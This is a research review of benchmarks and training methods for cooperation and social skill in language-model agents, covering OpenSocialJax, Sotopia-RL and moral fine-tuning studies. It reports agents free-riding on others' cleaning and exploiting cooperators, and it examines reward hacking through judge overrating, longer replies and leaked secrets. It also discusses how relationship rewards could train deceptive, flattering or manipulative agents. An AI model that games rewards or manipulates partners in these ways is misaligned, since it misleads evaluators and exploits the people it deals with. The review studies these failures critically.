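*OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested much stronger models in October 2026. The benchmark extends Cleanup and Commons Harvest by drawing a new map and new hidden rules for each episode from tens of millions of possibilities. The rules stay the same for five trials of up to 400 steps, so agents can use what they have learned. Agents cannot talk to each other, but they keep notes from one trial to the next. The instructions tell each agent that only its own apples count towards its score.

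In OpenCleanup, waste comes in five colours and three shades, and an agent has to pick up two tools in the right order to clean it. Agents must find out which of the 16 possible pairs work and what each one does. In OpenHarvest, agents must discover how an apple's colour and ripeness affect its value and the time it takes to grow back.

The researchers tested eight language models, mostly in teams of five copies of the same model. Almost every model earned more in the second trial of OpenCleanup than in the first, because its agents had learned which tools worked. For several models the gain did not last. To measure how widely a team shared the cleaning, Guo and colleagues calculated the effective number of cleaners:

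$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{1}{\sum_i s_i^2}$$

where s_i is agent *i*'s share of the cleaning. If five agents clean equally, this is 5. If one does 60 per cent and the others do 10 per cent each, it is 2.5.

The number of agents that cleaned fell over the trials for nearly every model. This does not prove free-riding, because a team may do better with two dedicated cleaners than with five part-time ones. Guo and colleagues also measured total cleaning. Teams of Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4 31B cleaned about as much as before and maintained their returns, which looks like a division of labour. Teams of GPT-6-Sol, GPT-6-Luna, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash cleaned less and had lower returns. One GPT-6-Luna agent wrote that it could "rely on other agents' cleanup while focusing on harvesting".

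In OpenHarvest, every team eventually ate the last apple. Claude Opus 5.5's agents earned 13.5 points each and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's earned 8.9, although by the end both sets of agents knew roughly 76 per cent of the payoffs. Knowledge of the hidden rules was therefore not the main difference between models. Claude's agents waited for apples to reach their most valuable stage and left some to help others regrow. From the third trial on, however, almost all of them concluded that restraint was not worthwhile because the other agents stripped the trees. The other agents were copies of the same model, so each agent was abandoning restraint in response to agents that reasoned the same way.

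Guo and colleagues then put five different models in the same game. They used the same maps and hidden rules as before, so changes in a model's return came mainly from its co-players. In OpenCleanup, where one agent can clean the river for everyone, Claude Opus 5.5 kept cleaning after it noticed that another agent never did. Its return was far lower than among copies of itself, while the models that cleaned least gained the most. The mixed team still collected more apples than any single-model team except Claude's. In OpenHarvest, where one agent cannot protect the orchard if the other four keep eating, Claude stopped leaving apples uneaten so that more could regrow, and its advantage disappeared.

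These results come from only three sets of maps and rules per game. The researchers did not train the models on either game, so the results show how general-purpose models behave in a new social dilemma rather than the effects of cooperative training.

### Cooperation or success among others

A high score in Melting Pot can come from cooperation or from exploitation, depending on the scenario. Leibo and colleagues write in their notes that an agent visiting altruistic cleaners should eat apples while the others clean, and that a rational agent visiting unconditional cooperators should exploit them. Averaging over scenarios combines both kinds of points, so the agent with the best average may be one that cooperates with reciprocators and exploits generous co-players.

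Prosocial training tended to lower an agent's own score but raise the scores of the unfamiliar players it met. Leibo and colleagues measured the effect on these background players in games where focal agents were not the majority. On average, background players earned more alongside prosocial agents than alongside agents trained on their own reward. The exceptions were mainly the chemistry and cooking games, where the prosocial agents had not learned to do anything useful.

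Ranking agents by the background players' returns would create the opposite problem, because an agent that lets everyone exploit it could rank first. In Chicken, where both players do worst if both are aggressive, prosocial agents greatly increased the background players' mean return but made their returns slightly less equal. Leibo and colleagues suggest the inequality arose because only some background players found a prosocial agent to exploit.

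The total return of all players would have been a better measure for the 2023 contest. Agapiou and colleagues object to using it for zero-sum games, but none of the contest's four games is zero-sum. In the invented Territory example, killing the outsider would have lowered the total. A total can hide an uneven split of the work, as it would in the mixed OpenCleanup team, where one agent did most of it, so each agent's own return needs to be reported as well.

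Reporting each scenario's score separately would be more informative than averaging them. Cooperation with reciprocators is weak evidence of good will, because a selfish agent also has reason to cooperate with them. Scenarios with unconditional cooperators are more informative about motive, because these co-players never retaliate, and an agent that understands this and still cooperates gives up reward. In Melting Pot's Prisoner's Dilemma, the current score favours defection most in the scenario with unconditional cooperators.

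## Sotopia-RL: rewarding a language model for the state of a relationship

Sotopia-RL scores an agent using a language model's ratings of a conversation, one of which concerns the relationship between the two speakers. Melting Pot, by contrast, scores agents on things the game can count, such as apples. In Sotopia-RL, the relationship is an outcome that can improve or deteriorate, unlike in a reward-sharing network, where it is a weight that the designer fixes in advance. Sotopia-RL raised both relationship and goal scores in its developers' tests, but human raters saw hardly any advantage over simpler training, and a later retest by other researchers gave mixed results.

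### Two characters and seven scores

Sotopia-RL trains models in SOTOPIA, an environment built to evaluate social skills (Zhou, Zhu et al., 2023). Two language models each play a character with a personality, an occupation, a secret and a private goal. The characters may be relatives, friends, romantic partners, acquaintances or strangers. They take turns to speak, gesture or act, and the conversation ends when one of them leaves or after 20 turns. Another language model then scores each character on seven dimensions.

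Yu and colleagues gave their human raters an example in which Donovan wants his friend Noah to watch a comedy, but Noah would prefer something else. Donovan argues for the comedy and offers to buy Noah a bubble tea, and Noah agrees.

| Dimension | Range | Donovan's score |
|---|---|---|
| Goal: progress towards the private goal | 0 to 10 | 9 |
| Relationship: change for better or worse | −5 to 5 | 3 |
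| Knowledge: new and important information gained | 0 to 10 | 2 |
| Believability: natural behaviour that fits the character | 0 to 10 | 9 |
| Secrets: penalty for revealing them | −10 to 0 | 0 |
| Social rules: penalty for breaking norms or laws | −10 to 0 | 0 |
| Financial and material benefits | −5 to 5 | −1 |

The overall score is the average of the seven, here about 3.1.

For the relationship score, the judge considers the characters' prior relationship, whether the conversation helped "preserve or enhance their personal relations", and their status and reputation. Zhou and colleagues told human raters to reserve 5 for a change as large as strangers becoming best friends, and −5 for a break after which the two will never speak again. Merely reaching an agreement deserves 0 or 1, so Donovan's 3 seems high.

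When models played the characters, GPT-4's relationship scores correlated with human raters' scores at 0.56, compared with 0.71 for goal scores. When GPT-4 disagreed with people, it more often gave the higher score. Zhou and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 could, with some caution, stand in for human raters on some dimensions. In 2024, *SOTOPIA-π* used GPT-4's scores as a training signal, and Sotopia-RL went further by giving every utterance its own reward.

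### From a finished conversation to a reward for each utterance

The training has four steps:

1. GPT-4o plays both characters in 100 scenarios. Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters, learns to imitate these conversations.
2. GPT-4o reads each finished conversation and estimates each utterance's contribution to the goal, the relationship and knowledge. The formula given earlier turns these estimates into rewards, with equal weight for the three dimensions.
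3. Another Qwen2.5-7B learns to predict this reward from the conversation up to and including the utterance. This is the reward model.
4. The model from step 1 writes 16 alternative replies at the same point in a conversation. The reward model scores them, and training makes the better-scoring replies more likely.

Suppose GPT-4o gives Donovan's offer of tea a contribution of 1 to the relationship and his opening remark a contribution of 1/3. The formula multiplies each contribution by the relationship score of 3, so before rescaling, the reward is 3 for the offer and 1 for the remark.

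Sotopia-RL assigns credit among one agent's utterances, whereas the hidden-gift task concerns credit between agents. Utterances are easier to judge once the conversation's outcome is known, because an offer of tea does little good if Noah hates tea. Yu and colleagues tested this by having a model label utterances without access to what came next. An agent trained on those labels averaged a goal score of 6.69 on SOTOPIA's hard scenarios, slightly below the 6.76 from imitation alone. With labels based on the full conversation, the score was 7.81. The reward model's input during training still includes only the conversation so far, so it has to learn which kinds of utterance tend to lead to good outcomes.

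The goal score also depended on how credit was divided among utterances. In a comparison that rewarded only the goal, giving every utterance the same reward produced a score of 5.61, well below imitation. Giving all the credit to one utterance produced 6.64, dividing the score into shares produced 6.74, and Sotopia-RL's method of scoring each utterance's contribution independently produced 7.21. GPT-4o's labels agreed fairly well with those of four people who labelled 20 conversations, with correlations between 0.64 and 0.77.

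When a relationship deteriorates, the formula gives helpful utterances lower rewards than harmful ones. GPT-4o is instructed to assign a higher contribution the more an utterance helps the relationship, but this contribution is multiplied by the relationship score, which is negative in such cases. In a quarrel that ends with a score of −2, a kind remark with a contribution of 1 would earn −2, while an insult with a contribution of 0 would earn 0. This may have had little effect on training if GPT-4o's conversations with itself seldom ended badly.

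### What each reward taught

Yu and colleagues trained separate models on each of the three scores and on their average. The table shows results for the 14 hard scenarios, with the imitation model as partner and GPT-4o as judge.

| Training | Relationship | Knowledge | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 2.49 | 3.37 | 6.76 |
| Goal reward | 2.49 | 4.94 | 7.21 |
| Relationship reward | 3.61 | 4.92 | 7.24 |
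| Knowledge reward | 2.56 | 6.06 | 6.93 |
| All three | 3.41 | 5.53 | 7.81 |

Rewarding only the relationship raised the goal score as much as rewarding only the goal, which did not change the relationship score from its level after imitation learning. Combining the rewards produced the highest goal score, with a slightly lower relationship score than rewarding the relationship alone.

One explanation is that friendly characters get more of what they want because their partners concede more readily. Another is that a pleasant tone leads the judge to score everything higher. The ablation cannot separate the two, because GPT-4o assigned both the relationship and the goal scores.

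The combination's lead also depends heavily on the weights. Doubling the weight on the goal lowered the goal score from 7.81 to 7.05, which is worse than training on the goal alone. Doubling the weight on the relationship lowered the relationship score from 3.41 to 3.00. Yu and colleagues take these results as support for equal weights. But it is not obvious why rewarding a good relationship more heavily should produce a worse one, so chance differences between training runs may explain part of the pattern, and perhaps part of the combination's lead.

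The relationship scores are also surprisingly high. When pairs of people played hard scenarios in the original SOTOPIA study, GPT-4 gave them an average of 0.80 for relationship and 6.15 for goal. Even the imitation model's relationship score was three times as high as theirs. The comparison is rough because the scenarios and the judge were not quite the same. Still, an average improvement of 3.41 in a single conversation is hard to believe when a 5 means that strangers became best friends.

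### The claim that there was no reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising a measured reward without achieving what the reward is supposed to measure. Yu and colleagues argue that Sotopia-RL's advantage did not come from reward hacking, because it held with other partners, other judges and human raters. The table compares goal scores on the hard scenarios after training on the goal reward alone and after training on all three rewards.

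| Test | Goal reward | All three | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Partner, with GPT-4o as judge** | | | |
| Imitation model | 7.21 | 7.75 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4o | 6.57 | 7.39 | 0.82 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.61 | 6.71 | 0.10 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5.57 | 6.38 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 6.80 | 7.64 | 0.84 |
| **Judge, with the imitation model as partner** | | | |
| GPT-4o | 7.21 | 7.81 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4 | 7.35 | 8.25 | 0.90 |
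| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.49 | 7.35 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7.05 | 7.75 | 0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.49 | 8.05 | 0.56 |
| Human raters | 5.80 | 5.89 | 0.09 |

The results with partners other than Claude are good evidence of transfer to new co-players. With Claude as the partner, the lead in goal score nearly disappeared, and the average over all seven dimensions was 3.24, compared with 3.43 after goal-only training.

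The results with other judges show that the improvement does not depend on a quirk of GPT-4o, but they cannot rule out a bias that language models share, such as favoring long, warm replies. Only human ratings can test for that, and they show a lead of 0.09, compared with 0.60 in GPT-4o's ratings.

Four annotators from the project rated 28 conversations for each training method, without knowing which method had produced them. GPT-4o's average score was 1.41 points higher than theirs for the goal-only model and 1.92 points higher for the combined one, so it seems to have overrated the combined model by about half a point more. Yu and colleagues point out that the correlation between GPT-4o's and people's scores was highest for the combined model, at 0.87. A high correlation means that GPT-4o and the annotators tended to give higher scores to the same conversations, but GPT-4o could still have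 rated all of them too high.

The human sample is too small to settle the matter. If ratings vary between conversations by a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between two averages of 28 conversations each has a standard error of about 0.5, so the true lead could be 0.6 points or zero. The raters also scored only the goal, so the test doesn't show whether people would have seen better relationships.

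The length of the combined model's replies gives further reason for doubt. It wrote 77 words per utterance, compared with 52 after goal-only training and 37 after imitation. Yu and colleagues present this as richer conversation, but people in the original SOTOPIA study scored higher on their goals than GPT-4 did while using about 17 words per turn to GPT-4's 46. In *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models on a judge's goal ratings and found that replies grew longer without any real improvement in strategy. They added a penalty for length.

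The combined model also gave away more secrets. Across all 90 scenarios, its average secrets score was −0.61, compared with −0.09 after imitation and −0.06 after goal-only training. The model trained on the relationship reward alone scored −0.03, so that reward doesn't explain the leaks by itself, even though confiding in somebody can build trust. Something about the combination caused the leaks, possibly the longer replies, and the reward contained no penalty for revealing secrets.

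### Friendliness in the service of a private goal

In another example, Naomi and Sophia are camping on a cold night with one blanket. The trained model plays Naomi, who wants to share the blanket. Naomi sympathises with Sophia, promises to stay close to the fire, and then suggests sharing. Yu and colleagues present this as a success because a single utterance serves the relationship, knowledge and the goal at once. However, someone who only wanted the blanket might say the same thing as a considerate friend.

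The design favours the second reading. Yu and colleagues describe the relationship and knowledge rewards as auxiliary rewards that support the goal, and they judge the method mainly by its goal score. The goal belongs to one character and is hidden from the other. With a team reward or a share in a co-player's return, an agent gains when its partner does well. Sotopia-RL instead rewards Naomi if Sophia *seems* closer to her by the end, whether or not Sophia slept warmly.

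Such a reward could encourage deception. Yu and colleagues observe that a misleading claim can secure a better deal in a negotiation. They instruct GPT-4o to judge how critical an utterance was and to disregard its quality, so a successful lie could earn full credit towards the goal. It would not lower the relationship score unless the partner found out before the conversation ended. The lie might lower the social-rules score, but the combined reward excludes that score. The trained model showed no sign of breaking more rules, since its social-rules score on the hard scenarios was −0.06, the same as after imitation. Both research teams nonetheless warn that this kind of training could produce manipulative agents.

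Flattery is a milder version of the problem. Because the three rewards have equal weight after rescaling, a reply can make up for a loss on the goal with an equal gain on the relationship, and praise is an easy way to get one. SOTOPIA's best safeguard is its believability dimension, which partly measures whether a character is too polite for the situation. When Yu and colleagues added believability to the reward, the goal score fell from 7.81 to 6.30, and they left believability out. The combined model's believability score did not fall, but nearly every model in the study scored about 9 out of 10, so the judge may not be sensitive enough to detect excessive politeness.

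Reporting the partner's goal score next to the trained model's would help. If Naomi's gains left Sophia worse off, the friendliness was a bargaining technique. Scenarios in which the agent must give up its goal to be kind would be even more informative, for the same reason that unconditional cooperators are informative in Melting Pot.

### Successors in 2026

*SAVOIR* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) criticizes Sotopia-RL for crediting an utterance based on what happened to follow it, since a good remark may get a poor response by chance. Its method removes some of an agent's utterances from a conversation, simulates how the conversation might continue, and scores the results. It then credits each utterance with its Shapley value, a game-theory measure of a player's average contribution across every order in which the players could join.

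Suppose a conversation is worth 4 without a greeting or a proposal, 5 with only the greeting, 6 with only the proposal, and 9 with both. The greeting adds 1 if it is counted first and 3 if it is counted second, so its value is the average, 2. The proposal adds 2 if it is counted first and 4 if it is counted second, so its value is 3. The two values add up to the full gain of 5.

With GPT-4o as partner on the hard scenarios, SAVOIR had a goal score of 7.18, compared with 6.68 for Sotopia-RL. But Yu and colleagues reported 7.17 for Sotopia-RL in the same setting, and 7.39 in their test of different partners. SAVOIR's advantage of 0.50 is therefore smaller than the 0.71 difference between the highest and lowest scores reported for Sotopia-RL.

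*SocialRL* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) trains on whole conversations, so a reward at the end can reinforce a remark made much earlier. At each turn, a language model also writes a few pass-or-fail criteria for six qualities. One of these, relational attunement, covers tact, warmth and attention to the partner's feelings. The weighting favours rapport early in the conversation, progress towards the goal in the middle, and a balance of the two at the end.

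Sotopia-RL's relationship judge measures only how much the *partner's* opinion of the trained character changed, which is narrower than what SOTOPIA's judge measures. Three people rated relationship change in 100 conversations, and their average ratings correlated with the judge's at 0.95. That is much better agreement than GPT-4 achieved in 2023, although these raters were also observers rather than participants.

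Wang and colleagues retested Sotopia-RL by training their own version. The table shows averages over four partner models, the strongest of which is GPT-5.5. In the first benchmark, the goal score is the percentage of goals achieved and the relationship score runs from −1 to 1. The other benchmarks use the original scales.

| Benchmark and score | Untrained | Imitation | Sotopia-RL | SocialRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
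| SOTOPIA-π: goal | 42.3% | 47.4% | 48.6% | 52.3% |
| SOTOPIA-π: relationship | 0.311 | 0.292 | 0.260 | 0.358 |
| All SOTOPIA scenarios: goal | 5.78 | 6.34 | 6.53 | 6.95 |
| All SOTOPIA scenarios: relationship | 1.99 | 2.09 | 2.18 | 2.18 |
| Hard scenarios: goal | 4.55 | 4.68 | 5.09 | 5.99 |
| Hard scenarios: relationship | 1.83 | 1.67 | 1.79 | 1.81 |

Sotopia-RL still improved goal scores, but only slightly more than imitation did. With GPT-5.5 as partner on the hard scenarios, it scored 4.34, below imitation's 5.11. Its relationship scores fell below those of the untrained model on two of the three benchmarks, although relationship was a third of its reward. Researchers with a competing method ran this retest, and a poor reconstruction of Sotopia-RL could also explain its weak results. SocialRL did not raise the relationship score on the hard scenarios either.

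The effect of a relational reward is clearer in SocialRL's ablation. With GPT-5.5 as partner on SOTOPIA-π, removing relational attunement from the reward lowered the relationship score from 0.516 to 0.401 but goal success only from 63.3 to 61.8 per cent. In this system, rewarding attention to the partner mainly improved the relationship score.

One of Wang and colleagues' examples suggests that their judge cannot distinguish tact from agreeableness. Ethan has to get Benjamin, a slow player, to speed up a board game without offending him. The untrained model tells Benjamin to take his time and then agrees with everything he proposes, including a time limit. The trained model suggests a timer itself and holds Benjamin to 90 seconds. The judge gave only the trained model credit for the goal but gave both conversations the same relationship score, +0.6, so a reward based on that score alone would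 not favor the trained model's approach.

### Longer relationships and the partner's own view

These experiments score each conversation separately, which makes a relationship easy to exploit. A character who talks a friend into a donation gets full marks, even though the friend may be less willing next time. *LIFELONG-SOTOPIA* (Goel and Zhu, 2025) is a benchmark in which the same two characters meet 40 times and remember their earlier conversations. In some of its scenarios, one character repeatedly asks the other to give to charity, and the task gets harder once the other has already given.

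The models Goel and Zhu tested, including GPT-4o, became less believable and less successful at their goals over successive episodes, while people did consistently well. Giving the models short summaries instead of full transcripts helped, but their goal scores dropped again in scenarios that depended on remembering earlier episodes. GPT-4 also became a worse judge as the histories grew longer. It overrated believability and missed repetition and confusion between episodes, so the researchers gave it a checklist of eight specific faults.

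They did not score the relationship dimension or test models trained with Sotopia-RL. Doing both would show whether gains in relationship score accumulate over 40 meetings or wear off as the partner recognises the technique. However, a language model playing the partner may be too forgiving for this test. Yu and colleagues list conversations with people as future work. In the Overcooked studies, people said how much they liked an agent as a partner after playing with it. Asking people the same question after several conversations with a trained model would measure the relationship more directly than having a judge read the transcript.

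## Moral fine-tuning: does cooperation learned in simple games carry over?

Sotopia-RL trains a language model on another model's assessment of a conversation. Moral fine-tuning instead uses an explicit formula, such as a penalty for betraying a cooperator, and trains the model on games simple enough for the formula to apply exactly. Researchers hope the model will learn a principle it can use elsewhere. In experiments so far, cooperative behaviour has often carried over to similar games and sometimes to new kinds of task. But in several cases the models seem to have learned a habit of cooperating rather than the principle in the formula.

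### Four rewards for one game

In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained Gemma2-2b-it, an open-weight model with 2 billion parameters, on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with the same payoffs as before (3, 0, 4 and 1). The prompt contains the payoff table and both players' last moves, but not the game's name or any mention of cooperation. The model must answer "action1" (cooperate) or "action2" (defect).

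One of the rewards depends on a norm: do not defect against a co-player who has just cooperated. If a_i is the model's move and a_j its co-player's, the penalty at step *t* is

$$n_i^t=\begin{cases}-3 & \text{if } a_i^t=D \text{ and } a_j^{t-1}=C\\ \;\;\,0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

With r_i for the model's own payoff and r_j for its co-player's, the four training rewards are

$$u_i=r_i,\qquad u_i=r_i+r_j,\qquad u_i=n_i,\qquad u_i=r_i+n_i$$

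Tennant and colleagues call the joint payoff utilitarian, after the view that the right act produces the most total welfare. They call the norm deontological, after the view that an act is right if it follows certain rules. Every reward gives −6 for any answer other than the two permitted ones.

The table shows how much more immediate reward the model gets at each step by cooperating than by defecting.

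| Training reward | After the co-player cooperated | After the co-player defected |
|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | −1 | −1 |
| Joint payoff | +2 | +2 |
| Norm | +3 | 0 |
| Own payoff and norm | +2 | −1 |

Only the last reward clearly favours reciprocity. The policy that earns the most immediate reward under it is tit-for-tat, which copies the co-player's last move. The norm alone rewards cooperation and defection equally when the co-player has just defected.

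### Learning and unlearning selfishness

In the main experiment, the model trained for 1,000 episodes of five moves each against a program that plays tit-for-tat. In another, two copies of the model learned at the same time. Tennant and colleagues also tried co-players that moved at random, always cooperated or always defected.

Against tit-for-tat, the model trained on its own payoff learned to defect. If tit-for-tat starts by cooperating, constant defection earns 8 points over five moves, while constant cooperation earns 15. Tennant and colleagues nevertheless treat defection as the rational policy. Their "selfish" model seems to have learned only from each move's immediate payoff, and a selfish model that planned ahead might have cooperated too.

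The other rewards mostly had the effects listed in the table. With the joint payoff, the model learned to cooperate. With the norm, it almost never defected against a cooperator, and it came to prefer cooperation in general, which the reward did not require. With the combined reward, it cooperated and defected about equally often but still avoided defecting against cooperators. When two models learned together, the joint-payoff and combined rewards led to slightly more defection.

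To see whether a model could unlearn selfishness, the researchers rewarded it for its own payoff for 500 episodes, then for following the norm or raising the joint payoff for another 500. It became more cooperative, but less so than models trained on a moral reward from the start. In later tests, though, it played much like them. Unlearning here means a change in behavior, and nothing suggests that the model had forgotten how to exploit a cooperator.

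### Transfer to four other games

The researchers then tested the models in four new games with two players and two actions each. Chicken and Stag Hunt appeared earlier in this report. In Bach or Stravinsky, two people want to go to a concert together but prefer different composers. In Defective Coordination, each player gets 4 if both defect, 1 if both cooperate, and nothing if their choices differ. The co-player in these tests moved at random.

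One can use the individual payoffs to calculate the joint payoff for each outcome and find the choice with the highest average joint payoff when the co-player picks each action half the time.

| Game | Both cooperate | One cooperates | Both defect | Best choice for joint payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 6 | 4 | 2 | Cooperate |
| Stag Hunt | 8 | 3 | 2 | Cooperate |
| Chicken | 4 | 5 | 0 | Cooperate |
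| Bach or Stravinsky | 5 | 0 | 5 | Either |
| Defective Coordination | 2 | 0 | 8 | Defect |

The model trained on the joint payoff almost always cooperated, whatever the game and whatever its co-player had just done. In four of the five games, always cooperating maximises the joint payoff. Only the fifth, Defective Coordination, could therefore distinguish a model that maximises the joint payoff from one that always cooperates. The model failed to maximise it there, producing an average joint payoff of about 1 when always defecting would have produced 4.

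This is over-generalisation. In the training game, cooperating raises the joint payoff by 2 points in every situation, so a model that adds up the payoffs and a model that always answers "action1" get the same reward. Tennant and colleagues offer a similar explanation, and also suggest that the model may be unable to take its co-player's last move into account. Changing the payoffs during training, so that defecting was sometimes better for both players, would have rewarded the model for using the payoff table. Training in many Overcooked kitchens worked on the same principle.

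The model trained on the norm did better by its own standard. It rarely defected against a cooperator in any of the five games but mostly defected after a defection, so it was responding to its co-player. The joint-payoff model also kept the norm, but only because it hardly ever defected. A low rate of violations is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned the norm, unless the model also treats defectors differently from cooperators. The norm is also a doubtful guide in Defective Coordination, where "cooperate" is only a label for the action that makes both players worse off.

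Tennant and colleagues measure failure by regret, the gap between the highest possible moral reward and the reward the model received. By this measure, the models were better at maximising the joint payoff in Chicken than in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and worse in the other three games. Much of that pattern may arise because the co-player acted at random. With such a co-player, an agent that always cooperated would fall short of the highest joint payoff by 10 per cent in Chicken, 17 per cent in the Prisoner's Dilemma, 31 per cent in Stag Hunt, 50 per cent in Bach or Stravinsky and 88 per cent in Defective Coordination. No policy could do better on average in the first four games, so a larger regret in those games does not mean worse transfer.

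### What the action names had come to mean

A model that has learned to cooperate should choose the cooperative action whatever it is called. In the tests just described, cooperating was renamed "action3" and defecting "action4", and the models behaved much as they did with the original names. This rules out the simplest form of memorisation, in which a model only repeats a rewarded word.

But when the researchers swapped the meanings of the old action names, the models still chose according to the meanings learned in training, despite the new payoff table in the prompt. The selfish model kept choosing "action2", which now meant cooperate, so it looked very moral. The models with moral training looked worse.

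A model that had learned to prefer the lower number would pass the test with new names, because "action3" comes before "action4" just as "action1" comes before "action2". The researchers also rearranged the payoff table while keeping the new names. Swapping only the rows or only the columns changed little. Swapping both made the selfish models choose the cooperative action about as often as they had previously chosen to defect. A preference for the lower number cannot explain this result, since the action names stayed the same, but the result suggests that the models relied partly on the table's layout.

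Other-play solved a related problem in Hanabi by relabelling the colours at random during training. Randomising the action names and the order of the table in the same way would stop a model from using either as a shortcut to its reward.

### Prompts without a payoff table

The researchers also tested the models on prompts that were progressively less like the training format. When the prompt described the Prisoner's Dilemma's payoffs in sentences instead of a table, the models behaved almost as before. Their choices were closer to random when the prompt named the game but left them to recall the usual payoffs, and when it gave no payoffs and asked whether to clean the house with a flatmate or wait for the flatmate to clean alone. In both cases, the models with moral training still leaned towards cooperating, and the selfish one towards defecting.

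When a prompt mentioned only a game, two action names and the co-player's last move, the selfish model chose the "defect" name after a "cooperative" move more often than chance. This suggests that selfish training can spread beyond its original game too. But the actions had no consequences, so the result could equally come from the order of the names, as Tennant and colleagues acknowledge.

The selfish model is a useful control because it had the same amount of training on the same game. The untrained model could not reliably give a permitted answer to the structured prompts, so it is a poor control. The flatmate question is the best evidence of moral transfer in this set, because it has no payoff table to copy from and the two kinds of training moved the model's answers in opposite directions. But the effect was small, and the question covers only one everyday situation, which closely resembles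 the training game.

### The objection that the games were too alike

An and Du (2026), in *MoralReason*, argue that these experiments do not establish generalisation, because the training and test games are too similar and the training was long. The objection is fair, since all five games use the same prompt with a different table. In the printed examples, even the sentence about the last round is the same for every game. It gives the model 4 points and its co-player 0, which contradicts the tables of the four new games. If the tests used those prompts, part of each prompt still described the Prisoner's Dilemma.

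An and Du train on moral questions directly. They selected 680 scenarios in which people disagree about which of two actions is better. Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned through each scenario from utilitarian, deontological and virtue-ethics standpoints and picked an action for each standpoint. They then trained a smaller model, Qwen-3-4B, rewarding it for choosing the action that matched a given standpoint and for reasoning in that standpoint's terms. On scenarios left out of training, the smaller model's alignment score rose by 0.757 for utilitarianism and 0.450 for deontology.

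These gains are hard to interpret, because the score is not a share of decisions. If s^f is the model's raw agreement with standpoint *f*, then

$$\tilde s^{f}=\frac{\exp(s^{f}/\tau)}{\sum_{f'}\exp(s^{f'}/\tau)}$$

where τ is a constant that sets how strongly the formula magnifies differences. With τ = 0.1, for example, raw scores of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.6 turn the leading standpoint's score into about 0.79, so a modest lead looks like near-total agreement.

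The objection about similarity also applies to An and Du's test, although less strongly. Their training and test scenarios come from one dataset and share a format. In the test set, the first of the two actions is the deontological choice about 75 per cent of the time, so a model that always picked the first action would seem to have learned a good deal of deontology. This is a weaker explanation for the utilitarian gain, because the first action is the utilitarian choice only about 58 per cent of the time. The experiment shows transfer between moral questions, but it does not show whether a model can learn anything about such questions from a game without moral language.

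### Learning from worked examples

Two other projects test transfer between tasks that differ more. Both use supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, so they provide evidence about transfer but not about whether a moral reward produces it.

Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, started with GPT-4o, a 2024 model that already cooperated too readily. In a Prisoner's Dilemma where one player moves first, it cooperated as first mover 97 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent for people, and changing the payoffs made little difference. As second mover, it almost always defected if the first mover had. A model can therefore cooperate habitually before any moral training, although the reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini hardly ever cooperated in the same game.

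The researchers fine-tuned one version of GPT-4o on the choices of a purely self-interested player and another on those of a "moral" player, who partly asks what would happen if everyone acted the same way. For a strategy *x* and a belief ŷ about the other player's strategy, the moral player's utility is

$$u(x)=(1-\kappa)\,\mathbb E[r_i\mid x,\hat y]+\kappa\,\mathbb E[r_i\mid x,x]$$

where κ is the weight on the moral question. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that Gemma played, cooperating costs 1 point in the first term and gains 2 in the second, because everyone cooperating pays 3 and everyone defecting pays 1. The player should therefore cooperate when κ exceeds 1/3. In Defective Coordination, by contrast, the second term favours defecting, by 4 to 1. A model that really applied this rule would avoid the joint-payoff model's mistake.

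Both fine-tuned versions then answered questions about self-driving cars that must choose whom to save, and both preferred to save more lives. The self-interested version became less willing to buy such a car when family members would be riding in it, while the moral version's preferences stayed the same. These results fit the training, even though the questions were very different from payoff tables.

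In a second test, models set prices for two competing sellers. The moral version charged less than the self-interested one, whether the prompt encouraged competition or hinted at collusion. Lower prices are good for customers, but the formula predicts the monopoly price, because that price earns a seller the most if its rival charges the same. Lu and colleagues interpret the low prices as a sign that moral preferences favour competition. A simpler explanation is that training gave the model a general idea of moral behaviour, which it also applied to customers. The training clearly affected behaviour in a new kind of task, but the exact objective did not carry over.

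Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Align Once*, report a larger effect. They trained Qwen3-14B on dialogues written by Kimi-K2, a more cooperative model. The dialogues came from a team version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which five agents discuss whether to cooperate with another team and then vote. The trained model then played Sugarscape, a simulated world where 100 agents need both sugar and spice to survive and can trade in pairs. After agreeing on a trade, either agent can break its promise.

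All the agents in Sugarscape were instructed to behave as exploiters. Trained agents completed a trade in 91.5 per cent of encounters, compared with 21.6 per cent for untrained agents, and 85 per cent of trained agents avoided starvation, compared with 13 per cent of untrained ones. Sugarscape was new to the trained model, but its partners were copies of itself, so the result shows transfer to a new task but not to new partners. The trained model may also have become worse at following instructions, which would make it look more cooperative because the instructions were to exploit others. A control model trained on an equal number of dialogues without cooperative content would help to distinguish weaker instruction-following from greater cooperation.

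The team game gives better evidence about new co-players. In versions of the game with unfamiliar stories, one trained agent among four untrained teammates raised their team's rate of cooperation from 24.8 to 62.2 per cent. The rate was 38 per cent when the agent could announce its vote but not argue for it, so its arguments changed its teammates' votes.

For training, Hsing and colleagues kept only dialogues in which agents cooperated and gave reasons based on collective welfare, even after their opponents had betrayed them. They removed any in which agents reasoned about retaliation. Training on these examples risks the same over-generalisation as the joint-payoff reward. It may also make a model easy to exploit, a side effect that *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) notes in earlier studies of ethically constrained models.

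### Pedagogical Games

*Pedagogical Games*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, addresses the question that An and Du's objection leaves open. It fine-tuned a language model with explicit moral rewards on games that contained only numbers and no moral language, then tested it in interactive environments with unrelated content. Harmful actions fell by up to 35 per cent, which would take an agent from 20 harmful actions in a hundred to 13. That was the best case, so the typical benefit was smaller.

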